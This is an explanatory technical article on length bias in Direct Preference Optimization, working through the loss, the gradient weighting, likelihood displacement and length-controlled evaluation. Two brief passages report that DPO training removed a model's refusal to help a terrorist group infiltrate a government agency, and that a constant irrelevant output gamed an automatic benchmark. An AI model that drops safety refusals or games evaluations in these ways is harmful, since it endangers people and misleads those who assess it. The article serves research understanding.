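# Length bias and gradient weighting in DPO and other pairwise preference losses

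## Training on pairs of answers, and what length bias means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The better answer is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that have used DPO or a variant of it.

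Preference-trained models often write longer answers than the models they started from. Longer answers take more compute to generate and more time to read, and many judges favor length regardless of quality, so a model can seem better just by writing more. Several papers attribute the extra length to the DPO loss itself, and a family of modified losses is designed to correct it. Whether that explanation is right depends on how the loss sums over the tokens in a response.

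### Tokens, log-probabilities and the end of a response

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model writes one token at a time: from the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice everyone takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

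$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.22 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.02. No term in the sum can be positive, so long responses tend to have much lower log-probabilities than short ones. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −100, and a 200-token response has one of −200.

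A response ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, so its length depends on the probability of that token at each position. If that probability were 1% at every position, the average response would be 100 tokens long, and at 0.5% it would be 200. Real stopping probabilities are near zero in mid-sentence and jump after a closing remark, but the example illustrates how small a change can make answers longer.

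Models can stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews examples of both. Some translation systems put too much probability on short outputs and stop early, while some image-captioning models have a weakened end-of-sequence signal and continue after they have covered everything. Preference training can also weaken this signal. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trained models for dialogue in autism therapy, tracked the probability of stopping from the point where the test set's reference answer ended, and found it consistently lower after DPO than after supervised training alone.

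### The DPO loss and where it comes from

DPO takes its picture of preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired contests and a close relative of chess ratings. Every competitor has a score, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

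$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which converts a response's lead in score into the probability that it is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Fitting the scores means making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss, the negative of the log-sigmoid $\log\sigma$, is 4.02 at $z=-4$, 0.69 at $z=0$ and 0.02 at $z=4$. It is close to the size of the score gap when the rejected response scores much higher, and close to zero when the chosen response has a comfortable lead.

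Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model in this way and then looks for the language model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually one that has already had supervised training on example answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

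This objective has an exact solution, which earlier work had already found:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to one. The trouble is that $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

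$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, all that remains of each reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model:

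$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss puts the two log-ratios of a pair into the log-sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and the average running over the pairs in the dataset. There is no reward model left to train. Beta times the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards, the number inside the log-sigmoid, is the margin.

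In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −80, and after some training the model being trained gives −110 and −90. The log-ratios are then +10 and −10, the implicit rewards are +1 and −1, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. The original gap of 40 between the log-probabilities, which came from length, does not affect the loss, because the loss uses only the change in each response's log-probability from its value under the reference model. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so the margin is zero for every pair, however unequal the lengths. A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

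The loss still depends on length, though, because a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the log-ratio of a 100-token response rises by 5 and that of a 400-token response rises by 20. How this affects the trained model depends on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update.

### Three meanings of "length bias"

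Researchers first studied verbosity closely in RLHF with a separate reward model. Earlier papers had reported that answers grew longer during training, but largely attributed this to PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the growth mainly to the reward models, whose scores closely tracked length. It also showed that a reward for length alone worked almost as well as a learned one. On the question-answering dataset WebGPT, the length-only reward produced a 56% win rate over the starting model, compared with 58% for standard training.

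The phrase "length bias" has come to mean several things. Its oldest meaning is a preference for longer answers in the data or in the judge. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report small gaps in average length: chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected responses 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, also describes unfiltered preference data in which the chosen response is often longer.

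When a language model labels the pairs, its preferences affect which answers are marked "chosen", as Lambert points out. The DPO paper found one such preference in GPT-4. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model 58% of the time. GPT-4, with a plain prompt, preferred them only 47% of the time because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure rose to 54%.

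A longer answer may well be better, so preferring it is not necessarily a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate length bias from a preference for better answers by using two kinds of pairs. In some, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In others, the shorter answer was truncated and incomplete. Three judges preferred the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. All four judges nearly always recognised the complete answer when the other was truncated.

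Recent judges may be less biased toward long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in each of 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench, but cautions that the result comes from one scoring rubric and one way of measuring length. Deliberate padding is a harder test, so these low figures do not disprove the high ones found with padded answers.

In training data, it is also hard to separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) learns a correction for length during training, and on a dataset with human labels the learned values were between 0.69 and 0.81. An estimate that counts every win of the longer answer as bias gives 0.99, so some of the apparent preference for length is presumably a preference for better answers.

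"Length bias" can also refer to the loss, when its form gives long and short responses different weight. This is a property of a formula, and one might expect agreement about it. There is none:

- *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each log-ratio by the response's length on the grounds that the summed margin grows with the number of tokens, so that part of the reward gap reflects length and not quality.
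- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the sum working the other way: long responses have lower log-probabilities, so the loss can lean towards short ones and implicitly penalises verbosity.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", although its own experiments switch on a separate length-normalised version of the loss.

These statements cannot all be true of the same formula.

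Finally, length bias can mean that a model writes longer answers after training, which anyone can check by sampling answers before and after and counting tokens. Park and colleagues found that DPO-trained models wrote about twice as much as the answers in their training data, where chosen responses were only about 5% to 8% longer than rejected ones. But DPO does not always lengthen answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO shortened one model's answers on the ArenaHard benchmark from 1,254 tokens to 921. When answers do get longer, this is length bias in the strict sense only if training has lengthened them more than quality calls for.

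These meanings are easy to confuse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) has a single proposition headed "Length Bias", which starts with annotators who prefer longer answers, moves on to the DPO gradient, and concludes that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer. Each step may be right, but each needs its own evidence, because the first is about people, the second about a formula, and the last about a model's output.

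### Why a raw win rate misleads

Much of the evidence on preference losses consists of win rates, so a judge's bias toward longer answers can distort the comparison of methods as well as the training data. AlpacaEval 2 is the usual benchmark. The tested model and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

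Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length changes the win rate. They compared the baseline model with its own standard answers, changing only a sentence in the prompt. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is a regression. They model the judge's verdict as

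$$\sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term represents the general quality of the model $m$ relative to the baseline $b$. The middle term adjusts for length, where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so additional length brings smaller and smaller gains. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction $x$. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over the instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

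With this correction, the baseline's range shrinks to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Scores on the leaderboard also change considerably. A Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-sixteen sampling, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, that improvement just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

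Matching lengths directly gives a similar result. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, on AlpacaEval and on a version with reference answers of matched length. DPO improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.73 points on the ordinary benchmark and 3.20 on the matched one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.33 and 6.96. Length therefore accounted for about a third of the smaller model's gain on the ordinary benchmark and a sixth of the larger model's.

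The length-controlled win rate has its own weaknesses. It uses fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt, and it corrects only for length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. The win rate also does not measure how much a model writes. A model could double its output and keep a high score, so any claim that a loss makes models verbose needs token counts as well as win rates.

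Such counts do not establish the cause. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) names two candidates for DPO's long answers, a correlation between length and preference in the training data and DPO's own optimisation mechanism. Only the second would put the fault in the loss and justify changing it on that ground. Unequal weighting of long and short responses does not by itself show that the loss makes the trained model write longer, because a loss that pushes a long chosen response up harder will also push a long rejected response down harder.

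## How the DPO gradient weights short and long responses

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each model parameter changes. In DPO, it separates into one weight for the whole pair and one contribution from each token, so the effect of length is fairly easy to work out.

### From the loss to a coefficient for each token

For a single pair, write $m$ for the margin:

$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

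The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Raising the margin always lowers the loss, quickly when the margin is negative and hardly at all once it is large and positive.

The margin in turn depends on the model's parameters, $\theta$. The reference model is frozen, so its part of each log-ratio drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

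The chain rule multiplies this by the slope of the loss. Written out token by token, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

Lambert goes through the same derivation for whole responses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training moves against the gradient, so the update pushes the probability of every token in the chosen response up and that of every token in the rejected one down.

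The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair weight. It is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, using the implicit rewards as scores, assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

Multiplying the pair weight by $\beta$ gives the token coefficient, which is $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for each chosen token and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for each rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 2, these are +0.012 and −0.012. Prompt tokens and padding get no gradient, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out. The coefficient is the same at every position within a response. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this by drawing DPO's coefficients as a row of identical boxes.

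All the tokens in a pair share one weight because DPO applies the log-sigmoid once, to the whole sum. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) move the sum outside the log-sigmoid, which gives the tokens separate weights.

### The first training step

Before the first training step, every margin is zero, so every pair has weight 0.5 and every token's coefficient has magnitude $\beta/2$, whether the token is in a 400-word essay or a one-line reply.

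The essay still pulls harder on the parameters as a whole, because it contributes more tokens. How much harder depends on whether its token gradients point in similar directions. Suppose each has size 1. If all $n$ of them point the same way, their sum has size $n$. If they are unrelated, so that each is perpendicular to the others, it has size $\sqrt{n}$. The gradient of a 400-token response is then between two and four times as large as that of a 100-token response. (Gradients that oppose each other could make the sum smaller still.)

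Swapping the two labels on a preference pair exactly reverses its contribution to the first DPO update. Any lean towards long answers in that update must therefore come from the data, for instance from a surplus of pairs in which the longer answer won. Several papers instead attribute such a bias to the gradient weighting itself. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that a long chosen response contributes more to the update, and *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* relays a similar argument.

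Tokens with equal coefficients can still have different effects. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With a coefficient of 0.05, the gradient on the token's score is 0.025 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0025 at $p=0.95$. Tokens that the model already finds nearly certain therefore contribute little, even though DPO gives them the same coefficient as the rest.

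This may partly explain a pattern that Shao and colleagues found in three families of open models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo. They compared the predictions of instruction-tuned models with those of their DPO-trained versions at each token position. The predictions differed most at the start of a response and progressively less after that. The models were also more confident about later tokens, with probabilities of up to 0.9. Doubling a response's length may therefore less than double its effect on the gradient.

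### How the pair weight shrinks for long pairs

Once training begins, margins move away from zero and the pair weights change. Three hypothetical pairs illustrate the role of length. Pair A has a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected response of 100, pair B has the reverse, and a short pair has 50 tokens in each response.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.05, with $\beta = 0.1$. Pair A has a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected response, so its log-ratios are +20 and −5. Pair B has the lengths reversed, so its log-ratios are +5 and −20. Both pairs have a log-ratio gap of 25, which gives a margin of 2.5 and a pair weight of 0.076. A short pair with 50 tokens in each response has log-ratios of +2.5 and −2.5, which gives a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38.

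Each token in the short pair now has five times the coefficient of a token in pair A or B, although the typical token has moved by the same amount in all three. A long pair reaches a large margin through many small changes, and the log-sigmoid then saturates, which makes its gradient small. *Limite 1B* removes this growth of the margin with length by averaging.

The sum of the absolute token coefficients roughly measures a pair's total influence on the gradient. At the first step, this sum is 25 for the long pair, pair A, and 5 for the short pair. After the drift described above, it is about 3.8 for each. For a pair with 1,000 tokens in total, it would have fallen to 0.67. At this stage of training, the sum is largest for pairs with about 256 tokens in total and decreases for longer pairs.

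In this sense, DPO has an implicit length regularisation, because the form of its loss limits the influence of long pairs without an explicit length term. The limit applies to long pairs rather than specifically to long answers, so it reduces the influence of pair A, which teaches the model to prefer the longer answer, and pair B, which teaches the opposite, by the same factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a different mechanism, attributing the regularisation to the need to assign high probability to every token of a long chosen response.

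A smaller $\beta$ delays saturation. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same log-ratios would give pair A a margin of 0.25 and a weight of 0.44, and the model would have to move much further before the weight fell to 0.076. Consistent with this, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral model at several values of $\beta$ and found that smaller values left more tokens with large changes in probability.

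### When both responses become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less likely, while the likelihood of the rejected one falls further. This effect, called likelihood displacement, differs from the assumption in the example that chosen tokens rise as much as rejected ones fall. It can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A pair with log-ratios of −10 and −30 has the same margin as one with +10 and −10.

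A model's probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports measuring such a shift towards responses outside the training data. The result is sometimes harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case where Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist group infiltrate a government agency, but could comply after DPO training moved probability away from the refusals.

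Displacement also breaks the symmetry between pairs A and B. Suppose every chosen token's log-probability has fallen by 0.02 and every rejected token's by 0.08. In pair A, the total log-probability has fallen by 8 for both the 400-token chosen response and the 100-token rejected one, so the margin is still zero and the weight is still 0.5. In pair B, it has fallen by 2 for the chosen response and 32 for the rejected one, so the margin is 3 and the weight has dropped to 0.047. Pair A, which favours the long answer, now has more than ten times the weight of pair B.

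If both responses become more likely instead, the order reverses:

| Change per chosen token | Change per rejected token | Weight of pair A (long answer chosen) | Weight of pair B (short answer chosen) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| +0.08 | +0.02 | 0.047 | 0.50 |

A short formula covers all four rows. Let $a$ be the average change per chosen token, $b$ the average change per rejected token, and $L$ and $S$ the lengths of the long and short responses. Then

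$$m_A - m_B = \beta\,(L-S)\,(a+b)$$

If $a+b$ is zero, the two pairs saturate together. If it is negative, pair B saturates first and the training signal tilts towards long answers. If it is positive, pair A saturates first and the signal tilts towards short answers.

This condition is weaker than displacement. It can hold even when the probabilities of the chosen tokens rise, as long as those of the rejected tokens fall faster. With changes of +0.01 for chosen tokens and −0.05 for rejected ones, pair A has a weight of 0.29 and pair B has 0.11. Whether saturation restrains or encourages length therefore has to be determined empirically, and the answer can change during a run.

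### Why the chosen response can fall at all

It may seem odd that the chosen response loses probability when the update is meant to raise it. The explanation is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, it changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

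$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much the two gradients overlap. Two answers to the same question often share words, facts and structure, so the overlap can be large. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the push against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's probability more than the push toward the chosen response raises it.

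Displacement is also more likely, other things being equal, when the rejected response is the longer of the two. Suppose a short chosen response has a gradient of size 10, a long rejected one has a gradient of size 20, and the inner product of the two gradients is 120. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by 100 − 120 = −20 units and that of the rejected one by 120 − 400 = −280, so both fall. If the long response is the chosen one, the changes are +280 for the chosen response and +20 for the rejected one, so both rise.

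The gap between the responses widens by 260 units in both cases, so a pair's own updates do not make it saturate sooner under either labelling. The differences in the table come from a drift shared across pairs, which occurs because a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in others.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some direct evidence of such spillover. After a single training step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely, and so did responses similar in meaning to it. The rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. The paper suggests that this spillover could lead to displacement when training covers many pairs.

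Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a more theoretical reason. They prove that the DPO loss corresponds to two different problems. The first is the familiar RLHF problem, which penalizes moving away from the reference model on any response. The second applies this penalty only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the best solution to the second problem leaves each response in the dataset with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability.

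The result shows that the loss allows displacement, but the result applies to ideal solutions, not the path of training. The fall it guarantees is also far smaller than measured falls. A drop to 37% is a log-ratio of −1 for an entire response, or −0.0025 per token over 400 tokens.

### Measurements of the drift

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained several models on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and compared token log-probabilities before and after training. After DPO, the average log-ratio per token was −0.30 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and −0.16 for OLMo-7B. Training lowers the log-probabilities of rejected responses more than those of chosen ones, so a negative average makes $a+b$ negative too. By the formula above, DPO then gives more weight to pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

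The difference in weight could be considerable. The Mistral run used $\beta = 0.03$. If −0.30 is the average of the chosen and rejected drifts, $a+b$ is about −0.6. For two responses that differ by 50 tokens, the margin is then 0.9 lower when the longer one is chosen than when the shorter one is. If the margin were 2 with the shorter response chosen, giving a weight of 0.12, it would be 1.1 with the longer one chosen, giving a weight of 0.25.

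The drift is concentrated in a small share of tokens, whereas this estimate assumes that it is spread evenly. Im and colleagues classed a token as an outlier if its log-ratio was below −2, meaning that its probability had fallen to less than 14% of its original value. Outliers made up 4.9% of tokens in the Mistral model and 1.8% in OLMo. Multiplying their number by their average fall gives about two thirds of the net decline in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10.

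So the margin depends heavily on how outliers are distributed. If they occur at a steady rate, a response four times as long has about four times as many, and the formula holds on average. If most responses have one or two outliers regardless of length, or if most of the change comes in the opening sentences, margins grow much more slowly with length and pairs A and B stay closer together. Shao's comparison of early and late positions gives some reason to suspect that the change is concentrated in the opening sentences.

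*ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined, markedly after step 1,000, while that of the rejected responses also fell. Such a run could start near the table's row with balanced changes and end in the row with displacement.

Once a chosen response starts to become less likely, the decline can persist. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a set of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the starting model also fell, from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. For the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, 93.72% of the chosen responses that became less likely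 in the first pass did so again in the second, but only 35.57% did so in every pass.

Part of the difficulty is that nothing in DPO directly holds the model near the reference during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the KL constraint applies only at the optimal solution, and a real run may end far from that solution. All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several used more training than is usual. They make it reasonable to assume by default that $a+b$ is negative in DPO, but they don't show that it always is. Logging the average change per token separately for chosen and rejected responses would show whether the assumption holds for a particular run, and it takes almost no extra computation.

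### From token coefficients to longer answers

A large coefficient on a long response raises the probability of that response's tokens, but most of those tokens have nothing to do with when to stop, so the weighting alone does not make a model write more. The gradient affects output length most directly through the end-of-sequence token.

DPO directly raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the end of a chosen response and lowers it at the end of a rejected one. It also changes that probability indirectly wherever a response could have ended but went on. Raising the log-probability of the token that came next lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to the alternative's probability. The end-of-sequence token's score therefore hardly changes in mid-sentence, where its probability is almost zero, but changes noticeably after a finished paragraph, where its probability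 might be 20%.

Suppose that pair A's 400-token response has eight such stopping points before its real end, and that its 100-token response has two. At each one, the end token has a probability of 20%, and at the real end of either response it has 60%. The push on the end token's score, before multiplying by the token coefficient, is then:

- −1.6 from the chosen response's eight stopping points and +0.4 from its real end;
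- +0.4 from the rejected response's two stopping points and −0.4 from its real end.

The contributions from the two actual endings cancel, leaving a total of −1.2. With the first-step coefficient of 0.05, pair A lowers the end token's score by 0.06 and pair B raises it by 0.06, so the effects cancel if the dataset has equal numbers of both. After displacement, pair A still lowers the score by 0.06, but pair B raises it by less than 0.006, so the net effect is to make the model more likely to continue the response.

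The example assumes that an update at one point in one response changes the model's general tendency to stop. Models do generalise across contexts, but the numbers are unlikely to add up so neatly in practice. The example still shows that the effect depends on how many plausible stopping points a response passes and how much weight its pair still has in the gradient, and only indirectly on the raw token count.

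Measurements suggest that the end token's probability does change. In OLMo after DPO, Im and colleagues found that the end-of-text marker accounted for 37 of 1,016 outliers (3.6%), which were tokens whose probability fell sharply. The marker normally occurs once per response, so if responses averaged 200 tokens, it would make up only 0.5% of all tokens and would be several times more common among the outliers than expected by chance. This fits the lower stopping probability that *TD-DPO* measured in its dialogue models, although neither finding shows which pairs were responsible.

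Training can also change response length indirectly, through ordinary content tokens near the start of the response. A model that learns to begin with "here are ten ways" will write a long answer even if its tendency to stop after a completed list has not changed. Tracking only the end token would miss this effect.

### A test with random labels

The weighting of pairs changes during training, but the test below concerns where training would end up. Suppose a coin flip decided which answer in each pair to call chosen. If the loss at its minimum still favoured long or short answers, that preference would have to come from the loss, because the labels would contain no information. Like the worked numbers above, this test is original reasoning and not a published benchmark.

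Take two responses and let $m$ be the margin when the coin picks the first one. When it picks the second, the margin is $-m$. The average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

With random labels, the average loss is 0.69 at $m = 0$ and 1.13 at $m = 2$ or $m = -2$. The minimum is at zero, where the two responses have equal log-ratios. If the data compared every possible response to the prompt, all of them would have the same log-ratio at the minimum, so the trained model's probabilities would be the reference model's probabilities times a constant. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the constant is one and the minimum is the reference model itself. The best model under plain DPO with random labels therefore writes answers exactly as long as the reference model's. A loss that adds a length term or leaves out the reference model generally has its minimum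 somewhere else.

Because a real dataset compares only a few responses to each prompt, the reference model is only one of many minima. For example, the loss does not change if both responses in a pair become less likely by the same factor. But training starts at the reference model, where the coin flips give every token coefficients of $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$ equally often. The average gradient there is zero, so nothing systematic moves the model away.

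The loss is neutral between long and short responses only on average over many labels. Most datasets label each pair only once, and a model that sees the same pair many times can memorize that one random label. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the global optima of DPO can include models that give almost no probability to any chosen response in the training set. A long run on a small dataset may therefore lose the neutrality between long and short responses.

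A modest length bias in the labels can change the model a lot, even if the loss itself is neutral about length. If judges prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found in their datasets, the best margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, so $m$ is about 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a gap of about 4.1 between the log-ratios, which makes the longer answer nearly 60 times more likely, relative to the shorter one, than it was under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 2.25.

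## Published explanations of length bias, checked against the gradient

Several papers attribute long answers to the DPO loss itself, but they disagree about whether its sum over tokens favours long or short responses. We can check each argument against the token coefficients derived above, $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for chosen tokens and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for rejected ones. The check applies only to the arguments, because a method can shorten answers even if the explanation for it is wrong.

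### Slopes with respect to a response's probability

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the probabilities of the two responses as variables and ask how steeply the loss changes with each. In the notation used here, their slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)} = +\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

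The first slope is $\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_\theta(y_w)$ times as steep as the second. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, each below one, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. If the chosen response is longer, the ratio is large, and the paper concludes that DPO mainly raises the chosen response's probability. If the rejected response is longer, the paper concludes that DPO mainly lowers the rejected response's probability, which it argues does not make the model prefer the short answer. On this account, long chosen responses have the most influence on training, and the model becomes verbose.

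The slopes are correct, but training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts the parameters, and a given change in the parameters moves a small probability by a correspondingly small amount:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The chain rule multiplies each slope by this gradient, and the probability cancels:

$$-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\cdot \pi_\theta(y_w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

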